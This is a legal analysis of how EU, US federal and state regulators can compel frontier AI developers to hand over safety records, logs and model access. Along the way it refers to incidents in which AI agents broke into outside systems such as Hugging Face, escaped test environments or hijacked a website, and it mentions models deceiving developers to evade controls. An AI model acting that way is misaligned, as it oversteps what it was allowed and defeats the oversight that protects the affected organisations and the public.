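Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission can order the developer of a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many kinds of task, like the models behind ChatGPT) to supply records, and it can fine a developer that refuses. The Commission does not have to persuade a judge, whereas a US official who wants records from an unwilling company usually does in the end. A developer that wants to contest the request or the fine has to go to the EU courts in Luxembourg.

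### What Article 91 covers

Under *Article 91*, the European Commission may request the documentation that a developer has drawn up under Articles 53 and 55. Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested a model and what the evaluations found. Article 55 also requires developers of models with systemic risk, roughly the most advanced ones, to assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Because a developer has to hold these documents anyway, the Commission doesn't have to show that it needs them.

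The Commission may also request "any additional information that is necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance". The command logs and staff emails from OpenAI's July intrusion into Hugging Face would mostly count as additional information. The Commission has to justify such a request, but it doesn't have to suspect a breach.

The Commission's power covers information as well as documents, so it can make a developer write something new. Alabama's power to do that under its own statute is doubtful. A request for the names of employees who raised concerns about testing would therefore have a stronger legal basis under the AI Act than under Alabama's statute, although the Commission would still have to explain why it needed every name.

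A request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Alabama's subpoena to OpenAI would meet most of these requirements, but it mentions no penalty and describes the suspected deception only vaguely.

The developer or its representative must then answer. Lawyers may reply for a company, but the company remains fully responsible for the reply. Developers outside the EU generally have to appoint a representative there, so the Commission avoids most of the trouble Alabama would have enforcing its subpoena against a company in San Francisco.

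The AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, may hold a "structured dialogue" with a developer before it sends a request. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical talks as officials' first choice, with formal powers to be used when talks are not enough. Until August 2026, officials could only hold talks. Agence Europe quoted Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, as saying that information requests "will become mandatory" from that month.

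### The size of the fine

Article 101 of the Act sets the maximum fine at 3 per cent of the developer's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies whether the developer breaches its duties under the Act, ignores an Article 91 request, or answers one with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

Commentators give different figures for the cap on fines for refusing information. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) puts it at 1 per cent or €7.5 million. The law firm Wilson Sonsini gives only the 3 per cent cap, which matches the text of the Act. Christoph's figure probably comes from Article 99(5), which concerns misleading information given to national authorities and to the bodies that certify AI systems, as a chart in Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* shows. For a developer with a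 turnover of €20 billion, the cap is €600 million, not €200 million.

The Commission must find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, and it must consider how serious the failure was and how long it lasted. An honest gap in a large set of files should draw a much smaller penalty than a refusal. The Commission could also treat a thin answer, like the one California complained of when it sued OpenAI, as a violation in itself. According to Sorainen's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), it has already done something similar under its foreign subsidies rules, preliminarily finding that the online marketplace Temu had failed to comply with several information requests.

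It is less clear whether the Commission can impose a penalty on a developer for each day of delay, as it can in competition cases. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments in the sentence on how to set the amount, but the sentence that gives the Commission its power to penalise developers mentions only fines.

### How EU judges review a request

No EU court appears to have ruled on an Article 91 request yet. The closest guidance comes from competition law, where the Commission must also state the legal basis and purpose of a request. In those cases, judges ask whether the Commission gave adequate reasons, whether the information is necessary and whether the work required to respond is proportionate.

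"Necessary" has a weaker meaning here than in ordinary use, requiring only that the Commission could reasonably suppose the document would help it decide whether an infringement had taken place. The courts applied this test to a Dutch electricity company's gas contract in *SEP v Commission* (1994). It is close to the American standard of reasonable relevance, and may be weaker still under Article 91, because the Commission only has to be assessing compliance.

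Companies have had more success challenging the Commission's reasons for a request. In 2011 the Commission ordered several cement producers to answer an enormous questionnaire about suspected anticompetitive conduct, covering many transactions in twelve countries over ten years. It described its suspicions in vague and generic terms, although it had first inspected the companies more than two years earlier. In *HeidelbergCement v Commission* (2016), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, annulled the demand. The Commission can give brief reasons at the start of an inquiry, when it knows little, but it must be more precise once it has collected evidence. The ruling was of little practical use to HeidelbergCement because the Commission had already dropped the investigation in 2015.

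*Qualcomm v Commission* (2021) shows that a well-reasoned demand can require a lot of work. The Commission had formally accused the chipmaker of selling below cost to drive out a smaller rival, and then sent it a further demand for information. Qualcomm objected that it would have to compile data it did not keep in that form, and that the Commission was making it do the investigators' work. The Court rejected both complaints, holding that the Commission was entitled to check the arguments Qualcomm had made in its defence. A developer that tells the Commission its monitoring was adequate should therefore expect to have to produce the figures to support that claim.

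In *Meta Platforms Ireland v Commission* (2023), the Commission had ordered Meta to hand over every document from certain employees that contained particular search terms. Meta complained that phrases such as "not good for us" would sweep in masses of irrelevant and personal material. The General Court, the EU's lower court, upheld the demand. Because EU law presumes that the Commission's decisions are lawful until someone shows a defect, the court examined only the search terms that Meta had specifically challenged. Meta appealed. Meta didn't need clear evidence of bad faith, as an American company alleging an improper purpose would, but it did have to argue against each term individually. If the Commission asked OpenAI for every message containing "escape", a common word in programming, OpenAI would need to show what that word brings up.

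Meta won better protection for private documents. The president of the General Court suspended part of the Commission's demand in 2020, and the Commission then set up a virtual data room where Meta's lawyers could object to sensitive personal documents before they went into the case file.

In *Orkem v Commission* (1989), a case about a suspected price cartel among plastics producers, the Court of Justice held that a company must hand over existing documents and answer factual questions, even if the Commission will use them against it. But the Commission may not force the company to admit an infringement, since the Commission has the burden of proving one. Orkem had to explain the circumstances of meetings between producers, but not the purpose of their price measures. The same rule probably applies under the AI Act. If so, the Commission could make OpenAI list every occasion on which a model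 entered an outside system without permission, but could not ask which of those incidents OpenAI had unlawfully failed to report.

Legal privilege is narrower in the EU than in the United States. In *AM&S* (1982) and *Akzo Nobel* (2010), both competition cases, the Court of Justice limited it to communications with independent lawyers qualified in a member state, which excludes a company's own legal staff. If the same rule applies under the AI Act, the Commission could demand memoranda that OpenAI's in-house lawyers or its American law firm wrote about the July intrusion. OpenAI should object in writing before it hands any over, because American plaintiffs might otherwise argue that it voluntarily gave up its privilege.

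### Challenging a request before there is a fine

Under competition law, the Commission can send a simple request, which a company may ignore without a fine, or adopt a formal decision, which the company must obey but can challenge at once. Article 91 of the AI Act combines the two awkwardly, because the Commission sends a "request" that the developer must answer. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that the Commission distinguishes between simple requests and formal decisions under the AI Act too, and that it has not disclosed which it sent to OpenAI and Anthropic. dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) describes the Commission's requests as binding.

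EU judges look at what a measure does, whatever it is called. Under *IBM v Commission* (1981), a company can challenge a measure that has binding legal effects on it, but not one that merely prepares a later decision. An Article 91 request appears open to challenge because it creates a duty backed by a fine. In *Deutsche Post v Commission* (2011), the Court of Justice even allowed a challenge to an order for information in a state-aid inquiry, where the only consequence of not complying was that the Commission could decide without the information.

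The Commission could reply that Article 91, unlike the competition rules, doesn't require it to tell the recipient about a right to go to court. It could add that its procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), use "decision" for a demand for access to a model but "request" for documents, and that a developer can always contest the fine. The last argument is the weakest, because the Court of Justice held in a 2020 ruling on tax inquiries in Luxembourg that someone who receives an order for information must be able to challenge it without first breaking the law and risking a penalty.

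A court would probably hear a challenge to the request itself, but a company normally has two months and ten days to challenge an EU measure. If it waits for the fine, the Commission may argue that it is too late to challenge the request. Suing doesn't suspend the duty to answer, so the company has to ask the court separately to suspend it, as Meta did.

### The requests of August to December 2026

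The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reported on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each briefed Commission officials privately before their incidents became public. The Commission made its first formal requests under its new powers in August, to more than 30 companies. In remarks reported by TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Virkkunen said that about ten developers had received questions on safety and about twenty companies questions on copyright, and confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients.

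News reports disagree about when the Commission followed up with questions about the break-ins. Bloomberg's sources said it did so in October. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) had connected the investigation to the hacks by 14 October. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which retells that report, adds that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists the specific questions went out on Friday 6 November.

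Her account is probably right. The subjects she listed in October (security, outside evaluation and monitoring) match her description of the August letters. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* also reports two requests to each company, with replies on 24 November. If the second set went out on 6 November and can be challenged, the companies have until about mid-January 2027 to sue.

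DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports that in November the Commission asked the two companies how many incidents there had been, what had happened in Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed since. These are questions of fact, so *Orkem* would not help either company avoid answering them. *HeidelbergCement* would help only if the Commission failed to state which duties it was checking. By then the Commission already had ample material from the August replies and some incident reports.

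Virkkunen said the companies had been reporting incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission had learned of some from the press. She also said that developers sometimes seemed not to know what their agents were doing. One report concerned a German website that OpenAI agents had hijacked. Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says* quoted a Commission spokesperson in September as saying that such reports were "not just a tick-box". A developer that doesn't know how many incidents it has had can be fined for an incomplete answer if negligence caused the gap.

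The Commission had not yet announced the expected formal proceedings when Stanciuc (2026) wrote about them on 6 December in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The proceedings would cover the hacks of Hugging Face and three other organisations. Opening them would not mean the Commission had proved anything, and the implementing regulation sets no threshold of evidence for doing so.

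### Who proves what before a fine

The Commission both builds the case and decides it, so the safeguards in the implementing regulation matter more than they would if a neutral judge decided it. As in competition cases, the Commission should bear the burden of persuasion on the infringement, including the developer's intent or negligence.

The AI Office needs less evidence to act urgently, only a prima facie finding of an infringement. Before it opens proceedings, it can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. MLex (2026) quotes Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer, as saying that the AI Office cannot restrict models from the European market. The Act's text contradicts him, but he has a point about enforcement, because the usual sanction for a developer that disobeys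 is a fine.

A developer could also argue that the Commission gave itself the power to order a product kept off the market. The Act authorised it to write detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards for fining proceedings, and such an order is hard to describe as either. The Commission's best answer is *Camera Care v Commission* (1980), in which the Court of Justice found an implied power to order interim measures in competition law. But that power exists to keep the Commission's final decision effective, and the Commission would have to show the same need here.

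Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The reply can be up to 50 pages long, plus annexes of evidence, and the Commission may ignore anything that arrives late. Three weeks is very little time to answer a case about millions of log entries, although a developer can request an extension by giving reasons before the deadline.

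The developer can see the Commission's file only after it has received those findings, so while OpenAI is answering Article 91 requests, it can't check what Hugging Face has told officials about the July weekend. After receiving the findings, OpenAI gets every document they mention, with business secrets redacted. Outside lawyers and technical experts it names to the Commission can normally read the whole unredacted file, but they may not show it to their client.

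A company cannot refuse an Article 91 request because a document is secret, so a claim of business secrecy matters mainly when the Commission wants to show the document to someone else. If Hugging Face had supplied server logs that revealed weaknesses in its systems, the Commission could have required it to justify confidentiality for each document and provide a redacted version, and could have treated the logs as not confidential if it didn't comply. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document even from OpenAI's outside experts if the harm to Hugging Face from disclosure would outweigh the document's importance to OpenAI's defence. The weakness of this test is that the Commission applies it while also trying to win the case, though a court can later correct its decision.

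The EU courts review the fine itself without deference and may cancel, reduce or increase it. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each request for information restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years, so even a request that produces nothing useful gives the Commission more time.

### Whether pre-release testing is exempt

OpenAI and Anthropic can argue that none of this applies to their tests. The Act excludes research, testing and development of AI models before a company places them on the market, and the prototype in the July test was never meant for release. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that lawyers were disputing how far the Act applies to these incidents. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) adds a third developer, Google, whose Gemini model entered three companies' systems during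 a test.

The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. The break-in at Hugging Face happened outside a laboratory, but OpenAI was not running a trial there. The exception seems to be about planned field tests, so it is a poor fit for an escape.

The Commission has offered a different theory. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes an official who said that the Act does not apply during testing but does once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. That policy is sensible but hard to find in the Act's text. A company places a model on the market by supplying it for distribution or use in the course of business, and an escaped model has not been supplied to anyone. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life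 Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, told MLex that the Act can't create a "regulatory black hole" when an agent leaves its test environment. His argument is about what the law ought to achieve, and a court that agreed with it would still need support in the Act's wording.

Another theory, which has more support, is that using a model internally counts as placing it on the market. The Commission told MLex that it might. The Act's preamble takes a similar position, but makes an exception for purely internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service and don't affect the rights of people in the EU. That exception may be one reason the Commission wants to know which incidents affected Europe, since it would be much harder to claim if a break-in exposed Europeans' data.

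The Commission's most promising argument relies on Article 55 and does not depend on the escaped model. The article requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from the development of their models, as well as from their release or use. Developers must also notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, which would make little sense if the Act did not apply before release. Bloomberg's sources said that officials could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. OpenAI would answer that these duties apply only to models a company eventually releases, and so do not cover a prototype that was never meant for sale. That answer is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also used in the test, and it fails for any model that was already on sale in the EU.

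Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that if the exemption does cover such escapes, the law needs updating. He thought the European Commission's plan to assess each incident separately gave companies too little certainty. The Commission's guidelines can't provide that certainty either, because only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the Commission acknowledges in its *General FAQ*.

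The exemption is a better defence against a fine than against a request for documents. OpenAI and Anthropic have released other models, so the Commission may assess their compliance, and it needs facts about the tests to decide whether the exemption applies. An American judge would probably treat the same objection as premature. EU courts also tend to read exceptions narrowly and to expect whoever relies on one to prove that its conditions are met, so a developer that withheld its test records would be withholding its best evidence that the exemption applies.

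OpenAI may have a simpler defence to a fine over the July intrusion. The duties on developers of newer models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission's power to fine them under Article 101 took effect only on 2 August 2026, and EU law forbids penalties heavier than those in force at the time of the conduct. The Commission would therefore have to rely on conduct that continued or took place after that date, such as an inadequate risk assessment that OpenAI left in place, a late incident report or an incomplete answer to one of the requests.

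## Audit rights and records kept ready for inspection

An audit right is a power, from a statute or a contract, to inspect records or systems without first suspecting a violation. By contrast, Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI because of an incident, and it had to name the law it thought the company might have broken. A developer facing an audit can't object that the records are irrelevant, because whoever wrote the statute or contract has already decided that they matter. It can still argue that the right doesn't cover a particular record, or that the auditor wants too much access to it.

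An audit right is easier to invoke than a subpoena but harder to extend to other documents. To enforce a subpoena, an investigator only has to swear that a document may bear on a possible violation, and the judge will seldom look further. An auditor has to point to words that cover the document, and a judge interprets those words independently. In 1986 a federal appeals court in Philadelphia made Westinghouse give its internal audit reports to the Defense Department's inspector general, who investigates fraud. Two years later another appeals court, in Virginia, refused to make the shipbuilder Newport News give similar reports to the department's contract auditors. The auditors' power covered records of what a contractor had spent, but the reports were the company's own judgments about how well it was run.

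### The constitutional limit on inspections

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and the US Supreme Court treats most searches without a judge's prior approval as unreasonable. Businesses have this protection too. In *See v. Seattle* (1967), the Court overturned the conviction of a man who had refused to let a fire inspector into his locked warehouse. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), it sided with an Idaho contractor who had turned away a workplace-safety inspector who had no warrant. The inspector could have obtained one without suspecting a violation, by showing that the business had been selected under a neutral inspection plan.

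In *City of Los Angeles, California v. Patel* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same principle to records. Los Angeles required hotels to record their guests' names, vehicles and payment details, keep the records for 90 days and show them to any police officer who asked. An owner who refused risked six months in jail. By five votes to four, the Court struck down the duty to show the records, because owners could not have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they faced a penalty. The Court left the record-keeping duty in place. It also thought the problem was easy to fix, since an officer could issue a subpoena on a simple form, without suspecting the hotel of anything, and a judge would be involved only if the owner objected.

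A state may order a developer to keep evaluation logs and may demand to see them, as long as the developer can first object before a neutral decision-maker. If the state skips that step, courts no longer presume that it acted properly, as they do with a subpoena, and instead presume that the inspection is unreasonable unless it falls within an exception.

The main exception covers closely regulated businesses. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police officers inspected a Brooklyn junkyard without a warrant, as state law allowed, and found stolen vehicles and parts. The Court upheld the search because someone who enters such a trade knows that inspectors will come and can expect little privacy. The government must still have a substantial interest in regulating the trade and a need to inspect without a warrant, and the inspections must be regular and limited enough to substitute for a warrant.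 In *Patel*, the Court held that the Los Angeles ordinance would have failed the last two conditions even if hotels had been closely regulated. Police could get a warrant without notifying the owner if they feared he would falsify his records, and nothing in the ordinance limited which hotels they searched or how often.

### Whether frontier AI development is closely regulated

The *Patel* majority counted only four closely regulated industries: liquor, firearms, mining and junkyards. No court appears to have decided whether developing the most advanced AI models also counts as one.

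The case against is mainly historical. The first state laws on these developers took effect in 2026, and they mostly require companies to publish documents they write themselves. None gives developers notice to expect on-site inspections. Someone who starts an AI company today accepts far less oversight than a gun dealer does.

The main argument for treating AI development as a closely regulated industry, which can be inspected without a warrant, is that it may be dangerous. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the majority found that nothing inherent in running a hotel posed "a clear and significant risk to the public welfare", whereas New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* includes a finding that carelessly developed AI could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks. The majority also gave little weight to existing hotel rules because most applied to many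 kinds of business, while the AI laws apply to a handful of companies. A short history of regulation does not rule out an industry either. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), the Court said it would be absurd if new industries such as nuclear power could never be inspected without a warrant simply because their regulation was recent.

Justice Scalia, dissenting in *Patel*, thought the exception for closely regulated businesses depended on what an owner expects rather than on how dangerous the business is. He listed businesses that lower courts had put in this category, including pharmacies, day-care centres, barbershops and rabbit dealers. His test favours regulators in long-regulated trades but would probably help AI developers for now, because they have had little regulation that would lead them to expect inspections.

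Lower courts are still working out which businesses count as closely regulated. Kansas's inspection rules gave a kennel owner 30 minutes to open his premises after an inspector arrived. When he challenged the rules, the Tenth Circuit (2024) sent the case back to the trial court to decide whether his business was closely regulated. According to a summary by the Animal Legal & Historical Center, the factors for deciding this include the history of warrantless inspections, how extensive the rules are and whether other jurisdictions have similar ones. In April 2026 the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, supported a Maine lobsterman who asked the Supreme Court to review the state's rule that lobster boats carry tracking devices. A law requiring AI developers to send their monitoring alerts to a regulator as they occurred would raise much the same question as the tracking devices.

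A court applying these cases today would probably find that AI development is not closely regulated. A licensing law with yearly government inspections could change that. The classification matters little for documents, because a regulator can issue a subpoena and wait a few weeks. It would matter more to inspectors who wanted to arrive unannounced during a dangerous test.

An inspection that included customers' conversations would be harder to justify than one limited to test logs. Lu argues in *Compute Monitoring* that forcing cloud providers to give the government access to users' data may be an unconstitutional search, particularly if the users had encrypted it.

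### What four state laws require

DLA Piper (2026) notes that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are nearly the same apart from audits. Most of their duties apply to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have revenue above $500 million a year. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA) applies to AI systems generally. Both TRAIGA and SB 53 have been in force since January 2026.

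| | California | New York (from 2027) | Illinois | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer publishes | Safety framework, report on each new model | The same | The same, plus a redacted audit report | Nothing comparable |
| Developer sends the state | Incident reports within 15 days, summaries of risks from internal use | Incident reports within 72 hours, the same summaries, ownership details | As in New York, plus the redacted audit report | Nothing until asked |
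| Developer must keep | Passages cut from published documents, for five years | The same | The same, plus the full audit report | No fixed period |
| Who can look further | Anyone with a valid subpoena | Anyone with a valid subpoena | Also a private auditor, yearly from 2028 | Attorney general, after a complaint |

The California and New York laws require a developer that redacts part of its framework to protect a trade secret to keep the redacted text, but they contain no general duty to keep the evaluation logs behind it. Developers must report incidents mainly if they cause death, injury or $1 billion of damage, or if a model deceives its developer to get around its controls in a way that makes such a disaster materially more likely. OpenAI's July intrusion into Hugging Face would probably not have counted unless its models deceived it in this way.

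Neither California nor New York has a clear way to check whether a developer follows its own framework, according to the law firm Akerman. An official who suspects a developer isn't following its framework has to use a subpoena. New York's bill originally required outside auditors, but legislators removed that requirement, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. The state's new AI office may adopt rules that add reporting and publication requirements. If it tried to restore the audit requirement by rule, a developer would have a good argument that the legislature had already rejected it.

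Texas has a hybrid system. After someone complains through a state website, the attorney general may send a civil investigative demand. The Act lists what the demand may ask for, including high-level descriptions of the system's purpose, training data, inputs, outputs and safeguards, the metrics the company uses to evaluate performance, any known limitations, and any other relevant documentation "reasonably necessary" for the investigation.

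The state shouldn't have to argue that a listed item is relevant, because the legislature has already decided that. But most of the items are summaries. To get raw logs, the attorney general would have to rely on the last item on the list and show that the logs were reasonably necessary as well as relevant, which is more than the federal job-discrimination agency had to show in *McLane*. A recipient has at most 20 days to ask a Texas court to modify the demand. The court must presume that the attorney general acted in good faith unless there is evidence to the contrary. That presumption seems easier for a company to rebut than the federal one, which requires clear evidence.

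### Illinois's annual audit

Illinois is the only one of the three states with frontier AI laws to require independent audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make the auditor's pay depend on the results.

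The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for its work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. To protect secrets, the developer can require the auditor to read these materials on the developer's premises without making copies or notes, but it can't withhold them because they are secret.

The audit in Illinois SB 315 covers only the section on frameworks, transparency reports, public statements and summaries of internal risks, although Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes it as an audit of compliance with the Act. The duty to report incidents to the state is in another section, so an auditor could check whether a developer followed its own procedure for handling an incident but has no clear mandate to check whether it told Illinois within 72 hours.

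Illinois officials will see less than the auditor does. The developer must publish the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it, but may make redactions necessary to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, or to comply with other laws. The attorney general's right to see the report on request is subject to the same redactions. The attorney general would need a subpoena to read the rest or the auditor's notes. In a dispute, the developer would probably have to justify the redactions, since it is relying on an exception to a duty to publish.

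The Act sets no specific penalty for refusing an auditor a document. It does penalise a developer that fails to have an audit "as required", so the attorney general would have to argue that an audit without the document wasn't the one the Act requires. Only the attorney general can sue, and the penalty is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one.

A developer might challenge the audit under *Patel*. The auditor is private, but the Supreme Court held in *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989) that drug tests by private railways under federal rules were searches by the government. Illinois could answer that it must sue to collect a penalty, and that the developer could raise every objection in that lawsuit. The developer would reply that it had to risk the penalty to get a hearing. That reply has some force, although the developer could avoid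 much of the risk by asking a court to rule on the document before the audit ended.

### The auditors promised to the White House

Outside auditors should begin assessing six developers well before 2028. On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic and xAI, and OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes their promise to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", who will assess whether each company's controls and monitoring work. An independent committee of each company's board is to receive the results.

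In early December the companies agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They have set no date for finishing an audit, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). The board committees will only "aim" to meet by the end of January, according to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

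Nobody can compel access under the accord. It creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The government doesn't appoint the auditors or prescribe a testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). An auditor will have only the rights granted in its contract with the developer, its client. If the developer withholds a log, the auditor can complain to the board committee or resign.

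The accord could still help authorities that have their own powers, such as Alabama and the FTC. They can demand an auditor's report, and a company that promised the audit to reassure the public would find it hard to argue that the report is legal advice. If a company falsely claimed that an auditor had approved its controls, the FTC could treat the claim as deceptive.

Shareholders may also be able to inspect safety documents. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, lets shareholders inspect certain corporate records if they prove a proper purpose. A shareholder who suspects mismanagement must show a "credible basis" for the suspicion, which the Delaware courts call the lowest possible burden of proof. Since 2025 the right has mostly covered formal records, such as the minutes of board committees and papers given to directors for their decisions. It could well cover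 an audit report that goes to a board committee.

### Evaluations by the European Commission

Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It may do this to check compliance if the documents it obtained under Article 91 are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. If it found OpenAI's and Anthropic's November replies inadequate, an evaluation would be an obvious next step.

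The European Commission's implementing regulation of July 2026 allows for access to source code, weights and the computers that host the model, and for "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". The Commission has to set out in a decision what access it wants, by what technical means and by when. Unlike an American investigator, it can ask for weights directly, but the access must be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives. If the Commission only wanted to know whether a model could write attack code, a developer could argue that remote access to a version without safeguards would be enough.

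The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging of the Commission's evaluators, so that the developer can't learn the tests and train its model to pass them. But the developer would then have no record of its own to challenge the results, and would have to wait for the Commission's preliminary findings to see the evidence. Switching off monitoring logs could also be dangerous during an evaluation of hacking ability, because the developer would rely on them to notice a model breaking out of the test. The regulation allows the Commission to require this only to the extent necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation, and the developer could propose that someone independent keep the logs instead.

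When the Commission chooses experts, it must consider whether they share owners, staff or resources with a developer, and whether they have had contracts with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. The regulation doesn't automatically disqualify experts with such ties, but METR might have trouble qualifying because it worked with OpenAI after the July intrusion, even though it knows more about OpenAI's models than almost any other outsider.

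A developer can object to an expert by submitting reasoned observations, but the standard of proof is high. The Commission may, but need not, end the appointment if the observations "manifestly and unequivocally prove" that the expert fails the Act's criteria, which include independence from developers. A lower standard applies if the expert's circumstances have changed, and the Commission can then act when the change calls the expert's independence into "serious doubt". The clause is also carelessly drafted, because it refers to observations under paragraph 4 of the article, while the right to submit them is in paragraph 5.

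A developer fined on the basis of the expert's findings might do better challenging the expert's impartiality in court. In *August Wolff v Commission* (2019), a drug company complained that the lead assessor of its medicine worked for a German agency that was opposing the company in another case. The Court of Justice held that the company didn't have to prove actual bias. A legitimate doubt about impartiality was enough if the authority could not dispel it. A developer should raise this objection before the evaluation begins, so that the Commission can't argue that it objected only because the findings went against it.

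### A dispute over an unreleased model's logs

Suppose a developer trained a coding model with 0.8 × 10^26 operations, used another 0.3 × 10^26 to improve it, and never released it. For six months, 400 employees have used the model every day to write code for the company's products. In its published framework, the developer promises to test a model's hacking ability before any extensive internal use. An auditor asks for the logs of that test, and the developer answers that unreleased models are out of scope.

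Under the Illinois Act, the developer would probably be wrong. The Act counts the original training and the later improvements together, so the total of 1.1 × 10^26 is over the threshold. Its definition of a frontier model has no release requirement, and the framework must cover decisions to use a model extensively inside the company. Only the transparency reports depend on release.

The harder question is whether the auditor reasonably needs the logs. If a summary lists the model as having passed, the auditor could explain that only the logs would show whether staff ran the whole test or stopped it early. The developer's best response is to offer a random sample of the logs, or to let the auditor read them at the developer's premises.

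If the developer refused outright, Illinois's attorney general could sue and would have the burden of persuasion on each point, including how much computing power went into the model. The attorney general would probably need a subpoena to get the computing power records. The auditor's testimony that it couldn't reach a conclusion without the logs would make a prima facie case. The developer would then have to produce evidence that other records would have answered the question.

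A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2 per cent of such a company's revenue, so the audit report may worry the developer more. The auditor must describe the nature of the information it reviewed, and a careful reader would notice if it had seen no logs.

Now suppose the person asking is a bank that pays for the developer's released model under a contract that lets it inspect "records relating to the security of the services". The bank would have to prove that these words cover the logs, and would probably fail, because the unreleased model isn't part of the service. It would have a better case if the released model had been tested in the same environment and the logs showed a flaw in it. If the contract excluded research records, the developer would ordinarily have to prove that the exclusion applied. Even a bank that won might struggle to show any financial loss, so it would need to persuade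 the judge to order access instead of damages.

An auditor hired under the White House accord could negotiate better terms, because the accord covers models during training as well as after release. But the auditor's contract would still be with the developer, which could usually end the contract, though it could not amend it without the auditor's agreement.

The European Commission would ask for the logs under Article 91. It could also demand access to the model under Article 92 and run the test again. That would show what the model can do, but not what the developer's staff knew six months earlier. The Commission would have to give reasons for the demand, and a developer that sued would have to show that those reasons were defective.

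The developer would argue that the AI Act's exclusion for pre-release testing puts the model outside the Act, and would probably have to prove that the exclusion applied. Its main difficulty would be the 400 employees who use the model, since the preamble's exception for inessential internal uses would hardly cover a model that helps write the company's products.

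## Missing or withheld documents and the presumptions they trigger

A developer can answer any demand for safety documentation by swearing that it has no such record. Outsiders can rarely check that answer, so the law requires someone to explain why the record is missing. Sometimes a court may also draw an adverse inference, concluding that the missing evidence was unfavourable to the party that lost or withheld it.

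### Four reasons for a gap

A requested document may never have existed. Instruction 7 of the Alabama Attorney General's subpoena requires OpenAI to say when it has no documents that answer a request, and the affidavit form requires someone to swear that the search was diligent and complete. To challenge that answer, Alabama would need a reason to doubt it, such as an email that mentions the missing report. The lack of a record can still hurt a developer at trial. If a developer told the public that it had tested a model for hacking ability but has no record of a test, a judge may infer that it never ran one.

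If the company deleted the document routinely, it has to explain the loss, because nobody else can. Under instruction 3, OpenAI must describe each document it no longer has, including its authors, recipients, date, title and contents, and explain why it is gone. For documents that no longer exist anywhere, instruction 6 also requires OpenAI to say who was responsible for destroying them, when, how and why. These requirements are reasonable for a deleted memorandum but impossible to meet for a million log entries that a server overwrote, since nobody knows what each one contained. For the logs, OpenAI could sensibly answer with its deletion schedule, the systems affected and the dates. Both instructions also demand written answers, which Alabama's statute may not allow.

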